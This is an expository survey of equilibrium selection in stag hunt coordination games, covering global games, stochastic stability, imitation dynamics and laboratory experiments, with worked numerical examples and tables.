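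Both example games can be part of one global game. Add an amount z to both hare payoffs of the low-threshold game. Then z = 0 gives the low-threshold game and z = 1 gives the high-threshold game. The payoff from S minus the payoff from H is 3q − 1 − z, where q is the probability that the other player hunts stag. S is better whatever the other player does if z is below −1, and H is better whatever the other player does if z is above 2. Suppose players see z with small errors. A player at the switching point then believes q is one half, so the switching point is z = 1/2. Players therefore play S,S in the low-threshold game and H,H in the high-threshold game.

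### Where the uniform belief comes from

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) extend the argument to large populations. A player at the switching point needs to know how many others have estimates above and below hers. Since all values were equally likely beforehand, she cannot infer her rank from her own estimate. She is equally likely to have any rank, so every possible share of others hunting stag is equally likely.

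Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally likely. A player can estimate the payoffs, suppose that every share of others choosing the risky action is equally likely, and choose the better reply. If her estimate is far from the switching point, this belief is wrong, because nearly everyone else will be on the same side of it as she is. She still makes the right choice by using it, since the risky action becomes steadily more or less attractive as the payoffs change.

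The player at the switching point knows how both estimates arise, and one half is the correct probability that the other player's estimate is lower. This answers Gold and Colman's objection that ignorance about the other player does not justify a fifty-fifty guess.

With more than two players, the global-games result differs from Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. In the group stag hunt that pays each hunter 1 only if all n join in, the hunter at the switching point believes there is a 1/n chance that all the others have estimates on the stag side, so she hunts stag only if hares are worth less than 1/n. In groups of three, five and ten, everyone therefore hunts stag for hare values up to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.10, compared with 0.38, 0.28 and 0.18 under Harsanyi and Selten's procedure.

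The outcome is often inefficient. In the two-player game with x, hunters give up the stag whenever hares are worth between 2 and 4. Morris and Shin consider a version in which two players first tell each other what they observed. If a player who takes the safe action gains nothing from the other taking the risky one, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly and choose efficiently. If she gains even slightly, as a hare hunter does in both example games, Aumann's objection to promises also applies to these reports, and they can no longer secure the efficient outcome.

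### Two kinds of dispersion

In the model of Hu and colleagues, each agent responds to her own belief without considering what the others believe or why. The spread of beliefs in this model only moves the boundary between basins of attraction, and a population in the low-threshold game still ends at H,H if all its members start with beliefs near 0.1.

In a global game, beliefs differ because players' estimates of the payoffs differ, and every player knows this and reasons about it. A player who is almost sure that she is in the low-threshold game cannot keep expecting others to hunt hare, however often they have done so before, because she can work out that they won't. Past play therefore doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected. This result holds even if the spread of estimates is tiny, and the spread need not shrink or grow over time.

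It matters that the hunters are all estimating the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their model with one in which a hare passes each hunter independently. Suppose there are two hunters, a passing hare is worth more than 4, and a hunter who sees none can go home and save effort worth 3. Hunters who see no hare can keep to the stag as long as each meets a hare with a probability of at most 25%, because the stag is then worth at least 4 × 0.75 = 3 on average. It is also an equilibrium for them to go home. Payoffs vary between hunters here too, but a hunter can't infer anything about the other's payoff from her own, so reasoning from the extreme cases can't rule out either equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson think that the right model depends on the situation.

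### Conditions and objections

The elimination can start only if players think it possible, however unlikely, that the payoffs make one action the better choice whatever others do. Park and Smyrniotis, in *Two-Player Binary Global Games without Dominance Solvable States*, relax this requirement for games whose payoffs change in jumps. In these games, a player who is unsure which side of a jump the other's estimate is on can have a dominant action even though none of the underlying games has one.

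David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extend the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*. They also find that which equilibrium survives may depend on fine details of the distribution of the errors. If so, vanishing errors still select an equilibrium, but an outside observer would need to know that distribution to predict which one.

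Public information is a more practical difficulty. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, cite work by Morris and Shin and by Christian Hellwig showing that the equilibrium is unique only if private information is precise enough relative to public information. Adding a public announcement to the game with x shows how precise it must be. The announcement and the private observations both have normal errors, and each hunter combines the announcement with their own observation into one estimate.

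Suppose the announcement is 2 and all errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. There are now equilibria in which hunters switch at a combined estimate of 2, just above 0, or just below 4. Consider a hunter whose combined estimate is 3.9. She must have seen far more hares than the announcement suggested, and she expects the other's estimate to be closer to 2. If the switching point is just below 4, she is almost sure that he will hunt stag, so she does too.

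For the switching point to be unique whatever the announcement, the standard deviation of the private errors must be below about 0.21 when the announcement's standard deviation is 0.5, and below about 0.009 when it is 0.1. This limit is roughly proportional to the square of the announcement's standard deviation. Morris and Shin use the same idea to explain why financial markets react strongly to central bank statements that contain little news. Traders learn from a public statement what other traders have heard.

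Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz (2007) raise a deeper objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They show that if the range of possible payoffs is rich enough, a tiny change in players' beliefs about payoffs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that treats the other players as rational, as expecting others to be rational, and so on. In the game with x, stag and hare are both rationalizable when x lies between 0 and 4.

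For example, take x = 1, where the global game selects stag. Suppose a hunter is sure that x is 1, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on for fifty levels, but the imagined hunter at the last level is sure that x is 5 and so hunts hare. A hunter who is sure of facing him also hunts hare, and the same reasoning applies at each level back to the real hunter. A similar chain that ends in a belief that x is −1 makes stag the only choice, even when x is 3. Both chains can be made as long as we like, so the hunter's beliefs can match common knowledge of x for any finite number of levels.

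The observation errors in Carlsson and van Damme's model are therefore one small departure from common knowledge among many. They lead to risk dominance because the hunter at the switching point thinks the other hunter's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than his own. In Weinstein and Yildiz's kind of chain, each hunter is instead certain what the next one believes. To defend the global-game prediction, we have to argue that people's uncertainty about payoffs comes from noisy observations of a common fact.

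### When the speed of learning decides

*Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) combines private information and past play in one model. In every round, each member of a large population chooses between a safe action that pays c and a risky action. The risky action pays a fixed but unknown amount θ plus the share of the population that took it in the previous round. Players receive private signals about θ over time. They don't see past play, but they all know the share that took the risky action at the start. The risky action is risk-dominant if θ + 1/2 exceeds c.

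The accuracy of a player's estimate is defined here as one divided by its variance. Koh and colleagues prove that if accuracy grows more slowly than the square of the number of rounds, the population ends up on the risk-dominant action whatever the starting share. If accuracy grows faster than that, the population ends up on the other action for a range of values of θ. When players receive one independent signal of constant quality per round, accuracy grows in proportion to time, so the starting share does not matter. If players instead meet at random each round and pool everything they know, accuracy doubles every round, which is fast enough for the starting share to matter.

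The square comes from how the cut-off, the estimate of θ at which a player is indifferent between the two actions, moves over time. In each round, it moves towards its risk-dominant value, c − 1/2, by a step proportional to the typical error in players' estimates. If accuracy grows with the square of time, the error shrinks like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the steps can cover any distance. If the error shrinks faster, the steps add up to a finite total and the cut-off stops short. Fading dispersion in the model of Hu and colleagues could move the boundary only by a finite amount for a similar reason.

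In an example from Koh and colleagues, θ is 0.4, c is 1, and 75% of the population starts on the risky action. The risky action has the higher payoff only if at least 60% took it in the previous round, so the safe action is risk-dominant, but 75% would be enough to sustain the risky one if everyone knew θ. Applying their equations with a signal standard deviation of 0.05 gives the following shares.

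| Round | Taking the risky action, one new signal per round | Taking the risky action, pooling with a partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 24% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 1% | nearly 100% |

When players learn slowly, the starting share appears to decide the outcome for several rounds, but the population then abandons the risky action. Koh and colleagues find that this change is sudden when signals are precise and gradual when they are noisy. A sudden collapse in a bank's deposits therefore does not necessarily mean that depositors have jumped from one equilibrium to another.

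The original global game is the special case in which players receive a single signal and learn nothing afterwards. The rounds of reasoning in the hare example then become rounds of play. The order in which information arrives can matter too. Lee and Mason (2006), in *Uncertainty, Co-ordination and Path Dependence*, study a game in which one group commits before another and everyone sees the same signals. A signal that arrives before the first group chooses affects the outcome more than an equally informative later one, because the first group's choices change what the risky action is worth to the second.

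### Laboratory tests

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran 25 sessions with 15 students each in Frankfurt and Barcelona, using a game that imitates an attack on a currency. A safe action paid 20 or 50 points. A risky action paid Y, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough students chose it, and nothing otherwise. In most sessions, the number needed was (80 − Y)/4, so when Y was 60, five students had to choose the risky action. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw a private number within 10 points of Y.

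When the safe action pays 20, the efficient rule is to take the risky action whenever Y is above 20, while a player with a uniform belief switches at 44, the global-game point. When the safe action pays 50, the efficient and global-game points are 50 and 64. With public information, students settled on switching points between the two. With private information, their switching points were slightly closer to the global-game point. Changes in the payoffs moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicts.

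Switching points varied about as much from session to session with private information as with public information. They should have varied more with public information if it left several equilibria open. Students with public information also coordinated faster and earned more. The experiment supports global games as a guide to how payoffs affect behaviour, but gives little support to the idea that common knowledge makes behaviour unpredictable.

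Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, tested what happens as the errors in players' private signals shrink. In their experiment, 202 New York University students played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. The state was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. The risky action cost 18 and paid the value of the state if it succeeded. It always succeeded when the state was 100 or more, never when the state was below 0, and otherwise only if both players chose it. The efficient switching point is 18 and the risk-dominant one is 36.

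| Standard deviation of the private error | Predicted switching point | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
| 0 | several equilibria | 21.1 |

More than 90% of students with private signals used a consistent switching point, as the theory requires, but as the signals became more precise, this point moved towards the efficient one instead of the risk-dominant one. When the signals had no error, more than three quarters of the students switched at exactly 18. In separate sessions, Szkup and Trevino asked students what they expected their partners to do. Students with precise signals overestimated the chance that their partner would take the risky action, and those with noisy signals underestimated it. Students seem to become more confident about their partner when they are more confident about the payoffs, whereas in the theory a player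 at the switching point thinks her partner is equally likely to take either action. Switching points were similarly efficient when Szkup and Trevino rematched students in every round, so having a fixed partner probably doesn't explain the result.

The important condition may instead be how finely people can tell situations apart. Morris and Yang, in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, show that there is a unique equilibrium, with uniform beliefs, when information about the state costs little and players cannot make their behaviour jump at an exact value of it. Goryunov and Rigos (2019), in *Coordination and Information Acquisition*, designed an experiment to test this. A dot appears in a rectangle at a random position from 0 to 3,000. The further left it is, the more a joint project pays, while staying out always pays 300. In one treatment, participants see the dot briefly before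 choosing, so their choices can only change gradually with its position. In the other, they place a vertical line in the rectangle, which lets them switch at an exact point. With the planned payoffs, joining is efficient up to position 1,700 and risk-dominant up to 1,400.

Rigos (2022) finds that participants' behaviour was consistent on average with the risk-dominant equilibrium when it changed gradually with the dot's position, and closer to the payoff-dominant one when they could switch at an exact point. The theory allows several equilibria in the line treatment, but participants' behaviour showed no sign of them. As in the experiment with attacks on a currency, removing the obstacle to coordination moved people towards the better equilibrium instead of making their behaviour less predictable.

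Players may also choose the best reply to a uniform belief without doing the reasoning behind it. In symmetric games with two actions, this reply is the same as the global-game choice, so experiments with those games cannot show which one players follow. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used games with asymmetric players, in which the two choices differ. The best reply to a uniform belief predicted individual choices better than the global-game equilibrium did.

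## Theories with rare mistakes: stochastic stability

In a global game, players settle on an equilibrium by reasoning about each other's information. In the early 1990s, economists developed another approach that requires almost no reasoning. Agents respond to what others have recently done, as in the deterministic learning rules, but occasionally one makes a mistake and does something else. Without mistakes, a population that has reached S,S or H,H stays there. Mistakes eventually move it out of either one, so which equilibrium is selected depends on how hard each is to leave.

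*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which the more successful action gains users, but random switches, called mutations, can occur in every period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable. In symmetric games with two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, but with more actions it can differ from the risk-dominant one.

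### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 12 agents play the low-threshold game. In every round, each agent plays against all the others and chooses the best reply to what they did in the previous round. With a probability of 5%, she does the opposite instead. Stag is the best reply if more than a third of the other 11 hunted stag, so at least four.

If the population is at H,H and three agents hunt stag by mistake, everyone hunts hare in the next round. If four do, the eight hare hunters have each seen four stag hunters, so they switch to stag. The four who made the mistake have each seen only three, so they return to hare, but they then see eight and switch back to stag. Everyone is hunting stag two rounds after the mistakes. It takes nine simultaneous mistakes to leave S,S, because after eight, four stag hunters remain and the population returns to S,S.

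The probability that at least four of 12 agents err in the same round is about 0.22%, so the population leaves H,H after about 450 rounds on average. The probability that at least nine err is about 4 in 10 billion, so leaving S,S takes about 2.7 billion rounds. In the long run, the population spends about one round in six million at H,H, wherever it started.

In a population of N agents, leaving H,H takes roughly q\*N mistakes and leaving S,S takes roughly (1 − q\*)N. S,S is harder to leave when q\* is below one half, which is also when it is risk-dominant. In the high-threshold game, the two mistake counts swap, and a population of 12 that starts at S,S moves to H,H after about 450 rounds.

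### How long the starting point matters

With ten times as many agents, the same calculation gives very different waiting times.

| Low-threshold game, error rate 5% | 12 agents | 120 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous mistakes needed to leave H,H | 4 | 40 |
| Average wait at H,H | 450 rounds | 5 × 10²¹ rounds |
| Simultaneous mistakes needed to leave S,S | 9 | 81 |
| Average wait at S,S | 2.7 billion rounds | 3 × 10⁷⁴ rounds |

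At one round per second, the small population would leave H,H within minutes, while the large one would take more than 150 trillion years. If agents reconsider one at a time instead of all together, mistakes can accumulate, but this shortens the time spent at H,H only by a factor of about 2 for 12 agents and about 20 for 120.

Rarer mistakes make the theory's prediction sharper, but it also takes longer to come true. At an error rate of 1%, the 12 agents take about 215,000 rounds to leave H,H. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, taken from Mailath and colleagues. Many people regard the layout as inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching independently are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time.

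Whether the starting point matters depends on the order in which we take two limits. If the number of rounds goes to infinity first, the share of time the population spends at each equilibrium does not depend on where it started, and as the error rate then goes to zero, it spends nearly all its time at the stochastically stable equilibrium. If we fix the number of rounds and let the error rate go to zero, the population ends up at the equilibrium whose basin of attraction it started in. For example, in the low-threshold game, a population of 120 that starts with 48 stag hunters goes to S,S, while one that starts with 30 goes to H,H. At an error rate of 5%, the probability that the second population leaves H,H within the next million rounds is less than one in a quadrillion.

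*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) distinguishes the long run from the "ultralong run". In the long run, a population settles at an equilibrium that depends on its starting point. In the ultralong run, random shocks move the population between equilibria so often that its starting point no longer matters.

### Neighbours

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that history largely determines play in large populations whose members are all equally likely to meet. Play reaches the long-run equilibrium much sooner when people interact only with their neighbours.

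Suppose the 120 agents stand in a circle and each plays only against her two neighbours. In the low-threshold game, stag is the best reply if at least one neighbour hunts stag, since one half is more than a third. Two adjacent stag hunters therefore keep each other hunting stag, and the agents on either side of them join in. At an error rate of 5%, two adjacent agents make a mistake in the same round about once every four rounds. Without further mistakes, the group then grows by two agents a round and covers the circle within about 60 rounds. Leaving S,S takes at least 60 mistakes, because they have to break up every pair of adjacent stag hunters.

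Weidenholzer gives general bounds for this model. If each agent plays against the k nearest agents on each side, the expected wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium is of order (1/ε)^k as the error rate ε becomes small, whatever the population size N. If everyone plays against everyone, the exponent is (N − 1)q\*, rounded up to a whole number, where q\* is the threshold of the risk-dominant action.

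Local interaction speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium whether or not it is the better one. In the high-threshold game, hare spreads around the circle in the same way, so 120 stag hunters would abandon S,S within about 60 rounds, while a fully mixed population of that size would stay there practically forever. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, find that convergence is slow on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast on poorly connected ones that resemble a line or a grid.

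### More noise

Kreindler and Young (2013), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection*, show that a large, fully mixed population can also converge quickly, provided that mistakes are somewhat rare rather than vanishingly rare. In their example games, the amount of noise needed depends on when agents make mistakes.

If mistakes are equally likely in every situation, a very large population at H,H always has a share ε of stag hunters. In the low-threshold game, this moves the population to S,S only if ε is above one third.

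Under the logit rule, agents make a mistake more often when it reduces their payoff by less. At a precision of 2.94, an agent who expects everyone to hunt hare hunts stag 5% of the time, but one who expects 20% to hunt stag does so 24% of the time, so each mistake makes further ones more likely. If everyone in a very large population reconsiders in every round, the share of stag hunters rises from 5% in the first round to 11% in the fourth, 20% in the tenth and 94% in the fifteenth. With a 5% error rate in every state, the 120 agents needed 5 × 10²¹ rounds.

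Below a precision of about 3.1, the low-threshold game has no quantal response equilibrium near H,H. At that precision, an agent facing only hare hunters makes a mistake 4.3% of the time. If mistakes are rarer than this, the wait to leave H,H again grows exponentially with population size. The same figures apply to leaving S,S in the high-threshold game.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

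The counting argument assumes that a mistake is equally likely at both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman (1996) question this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If mistakes represent experimentation, agents who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, while agents at the worse equilibrium have good reason to. Bergin and Lipman prove that if error rates can vary freely from state to state, then for any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes, some choice of error rates makes the process with mistakes select it.

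In the high-threshold game, it takes about N/3 mistakes to leave S,S and 2N/3 to leave H,H. If the error rate is ε near H,H and ε to the power a near S,S, the probability of leaving S,S is roughly ε to the power aN/3. This is smaller than the probability of leaving H,H if a is greater than 2. With an error rate of 5% at H,H, the better equilibrium becomes stochastically stable if agents at S,S err less than about 0.25% of the time. A constant-factor difference, such as erring half as often at S,S, does not change the prediction as mistakes become rare.

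Local interaction makes the prediction more robust. On the circle of 120 agents with one neighbour on each side, a single mistake can start the move from S,S to H,H in the high-threshold game, while the move back takes at least 60. The prediction would reverse only if a were at least 60. Weidenholzer credits Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi with the general version of this argument.

Predictions for fully mixed populations can also change when we add an action that nobody should ever choose. We can adapt a construction by Kim and Wong, described by Weidenholzer, to the high-threshold game with 12 agents. Suppose a third action, sabotage, makes its user lose 75 whatever the others do. A hare hunter who meets a saboteur loses 50, and a stag hunter who meets one loses 25. If one agent at H,H sabotages by mistake, each of the others faces ten hare hunters and one saboteur. Hunting hare then earns 20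 − 50 = −30 in total and hunting stag earns −25, so they all switch to stag. One mistake is now enough to leave H,H, but leaving S,S still takes several.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Bergin and Lipman conclude that the theory needs a model of why mistakes happen. One approach is to make mistakes less likely the more payoff they lose. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, compares three rules of choice by how difficult they make a mistake, meaning how fast its probability falls as noise disappears. With mutations, every mistake is equally difficult, however much payoff is lost. Under the logit rule, the difficulty is proportional to the payoff lost, and under the probit rule, which assumes normally distributed errors, it is proportional to the square of the loss.

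We measure how hard it is to leave an equilibrium by adding up the difficulty of every mistake on the way to the threshold. In the low-threshold game, a stag hunter loses 1 − 3x when the share of stag hunters x is below 1/3, and a hare hunter loses 3x − 1 when x is above 1/3. The totals below are per member of a large population.

| Rule | Leaving H,H | Leaving S,S | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
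| Logit | 1/6 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Probit | 1/18 | 4/9 | 8 |

All three rules select S,S, and its advantage grows as mistakes depend more strongly on the payoff loss, because leaving H,H takes fewer mistakes, with smaller losses, than leaving S,S. In the high-threshold game, all three select H,H. Lawrence Blume showed more generally that a symmetric two-action game leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever the probability of a mistake depends only on the size of the payoff difference.

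Staudigl analyzes games between two populations with different payoffs. He judges that the methods used in the wider literature will not produce a robust theory of equilibrium selection.

### Mistakes that come from differing payoffs

*Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002) replaces mistakes with random differences in payoffs. One agent at a time leaves a population and a newcomer takes her place. The newcomer observes what the others are doing and chooses the best reply given her own payoffs, which differ randomly from the average. A newcomer who cares unusually little for hares hunts stag even if everyone else hunts hare, which looks like a mistake to an observer who knows only the average payoffs.

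Selection then depends on how unlikely each such step is, which Myatt and Wallace call the depth of a basin of attraction, and on how many steps it takes to reach the threshold, which they call its width. Depth rises with the average payoff difference between the actions and falls with the variation in that difference across agents. The sum of the depths across a basin is its volume. Myatt and Wallace prove that, as the variation in payoffs vanishes, the equilibrium whose basin has the larger volume is selected.

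If the gain from matching varies as much across agents for stag as for hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected. If the gains vary by different amounts, either equilibrium can be selected. In the high-threshold game, the average gain from matching is 1 for stag and 2 for hare. With only two agents, S,S is selected if the standard deviation of the gain is more than twice as large for hare as for stag. In a large population, the required ratio is about 3.5 by their formula, if the two gains vary independently. Hare still has the wider basin, but newcomers with unusual tastes move the population out of it more easily.

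The payoff differences that Herrendorf and colleagues study can remove an equilibrium. Here, the differences are vanishingly small and both equilibria remain, so the starting point can still decide the outcome for a very long time. In Myatt and Wallace (2003), *Sophisticated play by idiosyncratic agents*, however, agents take a sample of past play as a first guess about their opponent and reason further from there. If the samples are incomplete enough, agents play the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever history they observe, so the starting point no longer decides the outcome.

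### Agents who like or dislike risk

So far, payoffs have already included any dislike of risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, instead treat payoffs as plain rewards and give all members of a population the same attitude to risk, r. An agent values an uncertain reward at

(1/r) × ln(average of exp(r × reward)).

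When r is zero, this is the expected reward. A positive r gives more weight to good results and a negative r to bad ones. In the payoff notation used earlier, where a stag hunter gets a or b and a hare hunter c or d, the threshold becomes

q\*(r) = (e^(rd) − e^(rb)) / [(e^(ra) − e^(rc)) + (e^(rd) − e^(rb))].

With mutations and a large enough population, S,S is stochastically stable if q\*(r) is below one half, and H,H is if it is above. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that if a > d and b < c, q\*(r) falls steadily from 1 to 0 as r rises. Agents therefore end up at S,S when r is above a single cut-off and at H,H when it is below. Both example games meet these conditions, because S,S is better than H,H and hunting stag alone is worse than hunting hare next to a stag hunter.

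The formula puts the cut-off at r = −0.28 in the low-threshold game and r = +0.28 in the high-threshold game. An agent with r = −0.28 values a coin toss that pays 4 or nothing at about 1.46, while a risk-neutral agent values it at 2 and one with r = +0.28 at about 2.54. In the low-threshold game, moderately cautious agents still end up at S,S, and only those who value the toss below 1.46 end up at H,H. In the high-threshold game, only agents who value it above 2.54 end up at S,S.

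The same pattern holds under the logit rule, but the cut-offs move out to −0.42 and +0.42, so the prediction for agents with r between 0.28 and 0.42 depends on the choice rule.

If b is at least as large as c, and a is still greater than d, attitudes to risk don't affect which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a game that pays 4 for S against S, 1 for S against H, 0 for H against S and 2 for H against H. Here S,S is the better equilibrium, S has the better worst-case payoff, and S,S is stochastically stable for every r. With more than two actions, the paper's results cover only agents who are sufficiently risk-seeking or sufficiently risk-averse.

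### Copying success

Agents may also copy others instead of working out a best reply. They already do this in the original model of Mailath and colleagues, where they move to the action that earns more on average across all possible partners. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, change one feature of that model by having agents meet one random partner per round and judge an action by what it actually earned. As mistakes become rare, the changed model selects the better equilibrium, even when it is not risk-dominant.

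Weidenholzer explains the result with a simpler rule, in which agents copy the single highest earner. At H,H in the high-threshold game, if two agents who hunt stag by mistake meet, they earn 4, more than anyone else, and everyone who reconsiders copies them. The population leaves S,S only if at least one agent in every pair hunts hare by mistake, which takes at least N/2 mistakes. If everyone reconsiders in every round and the error rate is 5%, 12 agents leave H,H after about 67 rounds and S,S after about 1.2 million. A population of 120 leaves H,H after about 7 rounds, since it has more pairs where both partners might err.

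The advantage of large populations depends on agents copying the single best result, but Robson and Vega-Redondo's agents compare the average earnings of each action. Among 120 agents at H,H, about six hunt stag by mistake in a typical round. If two of them meet and the other four meet hare hunters, the six average 1.33, less than the 2 from hunting hare. The result therefore relies on mistakes being so rare that stag hunters who meet each other are seldom averaged with others who meet hare hunters. At a fixed error rate, the risk-dominant equilibrium regains its advantage as the population grows.

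In Binmore and Samuelson's model, agents give up an action when its reward falls short of their aspiration, and then usually copy a randomly chosen member of the population. A single stray agent can start a move away from an equilibrium, and luck and copying can complete it, so the wait can be much shorter than with mutations alone. The model sometimes selects the better equilibrium over the risk-dominant one. In the high-threshold game, for instance, agents who aspire to 3.5 are never content with hunting hares, which yields at most 3, but are content with hunting stag when nearly everyone does. Such a population leaves H,H more easily than S,S.

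Letting agents choose their partners can also favor the better equilibrium. Weidenholzer describes a model by Goyal and Vega-Redondo in which agents choose both an action and whom to play with, and pay a cost for each link they make. In the high-threshold game, if a link costs between 1 and 2, hare hunters link to everyone, while stag hunters link only to one another and so avoid matches that earn them nothing. At a cost of 1.5, hare is the best reply only if more than two thirds of the population hunt hare, compared with one third when everyone plays against everyone. S,S is then the harder equilibrium to leave and becomes stochastically stable.

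## Laboratory tests of starting points and thresholds

In learning models, a group's first choices can decide which equilibrium it reaches. In theories based on risk dominance, global games or stochastic stability, the payoffs determine the equilibrium. Experimenters can distinguish between these two views by observing groups that play the same game from different starting points, and groups that play games with different thresholds.

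### The continental divide

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, designed a game to test whether groups that start on opposite sides of the boundary predicted by fictitious play move to different equilibria. In each of 15 rounds, seven players each chose a number from 1 to 14, and the experimenters then announced the median. A player's payoff depended on her own number and the median. The table gives some of the payoffs, in cents.

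| Own choice | Median 3 | Median 5 | Median 7 | Median 8 | Median 10 | Median 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 1 | −32 | −48 |
| 5 | 52 | 69 | 83 | 46 | 25 | 15 |
| 7 | 28 | 51 | 78 | 75 | 66 | 63 |
| 8 | 11 | 37 | 69 | 83 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | −37 | −4 | 40 | 89 | 98 | 104 |
| 12 | −100 | −61 | −5 | 78 | 99 | 112 |

The game has two equilibria in which everyone chooses the same number, one at 3 and one at 12. If the median is 7, the best reply is 5. If everyone then chooses 5, the next best reply is 4, and the one after that is 3. If the median is 8, the successive best replies are 10, 11 and 12. The game is named after the continental divide, the line across North America that separates rivers flowing to different oceans.

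Of the ten groups that played, the five with a first-round median of 7 or less all ended close to 3, and the five that started at 8 or more ended close to 12. If the starting side did not affect the outcome, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 252 times. Players earn 60 cents a round at the lower equilibrium and $1.12 at the higher one, or $9.00 and $16.80 over 15 rounds.

The payoffs barely help a player who has no idea what the others will do. If she thinks every median from 1 to 14 is equally likely, her best choice is 7, which earns 53.4 cents on average, but 8 earns only 0.2 cents less. If three of the other six players choose 7 or below and three choose 8 or above, her choice between 7 and 8 decides which equilibrium the group moves toward.

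Crawford (2015), in *Overview of Behavioral Game Theory*, notes that almost any plausible rule by which players adjust towards higher payoffs makes the same prediction, so the experiment can't show which rule people use. He adds that even if learning always leads to an equilibrium, we can predict which one only as well as we can predict the first median.

### Does a bad start cause a bad ending?

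The players in the ten groups produced the first medians through their own choices, so lasting differences between groups could also explain the results. Suppose half of all groups consist of cautious people who always choose low numbers and half of bold people who always choose high ones. First-round medians would then predict the final outcome perfectly, even if no player ever responded to earlier rounds. Economists call a true effect of past play state dependence, and lasting differences between groups heterogeneity. Researchers cannot separate the two just by observing how groups sort themselves.

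Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, separated them by assigning the starting point at random. Players in a group chose stag or hare. Stag paid $5 if the group's median choice was stag and $1 if it was hare, while hare always paid $3. In the ordinary version, seven people played two rounds. Then one dropped out, and the other six split into two groups of three for a third and last round.

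In the other version, three people played the first two rounds with four computers. All four computers made the same randomly selected choice in both rounds, which fixed the median. The three people then played the last round by themselves. Everyone knew these rules.

| Who produced the earlier medians | Groups of three at stag after a stag median | Groups of three at stag after a hare median |
|---|---|---|
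| The players | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The computers | 9 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

When the precedent came from the players' own choices, the median in the last round always matched the earlier one, as in the median experiments of the early 1990s. When the precedent was assigned by chance, most groups with a bad start recovered. Al-Ubaydli estimates the effect of precedent at 30 percentage points when chance assigns it and 100 when it arises naturally, and concludes that natural variation exaggerates the effect more than threefold.

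Both figures are rough. The 30 points depend on three groups that stayed at hare. Al-Ubaydli reports a p-value of 8%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives 12% even when one-sided. The twelve groups in the first row of the table came from only six groups of seven, so they are not twelve independent observations.

In a learning model, past play matters because it is evidence about what the others will do next. If seven people produce a median of hare, each of them learns that at least four people hunted hare. But if four computers produce it, the three human players learn nothing about each other from it. Some of the gap between 100 and 30 may therefore come from learning, which is a real effect of the starting point, and only the rest from lasting differences between groups. The 30 points measure only the pull of a precedent that carries no information. Al-Ubaydli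 explains this pull with Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points. The last median is one of the few facts that all the players share, so it stands out as something to coordinate on.

The threshold also depends on group size. Hunting stag pays off only if there is at least a 50% chance that the median choice will be stag. In a group of three, at least one of the other two players must also hunt stag, so stag is the better choice if each of them does so with a probability above 0.29. In a group of seven, at least three of the other six must hunt stag, which raises the threshold to about 0.42. Stag is therefore the better reply to a fifty-fifty guess about each of the other players, especially in the last round, although Al-Ubaydli describes hare as the risk-dominant choice. This means the groups that recovered were playing a game that favours stag.

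To look for lasting differences between players, Al-Ubaydli had them choose one lottery from each of 20 pairs and estimated each player's attitude to risk from the choices. Al-Ubaydli modeled the value of w dollars as w to the power r, where r = 1 means risk-neutral and a lower r means more risk-averse. In the all-human sessions, players who hunted hare in the first round had an average r of 0.52, compared with 0.67 for those who hunted stag. The gap was similar in the computer sessions, at 0.59 against 0.71.

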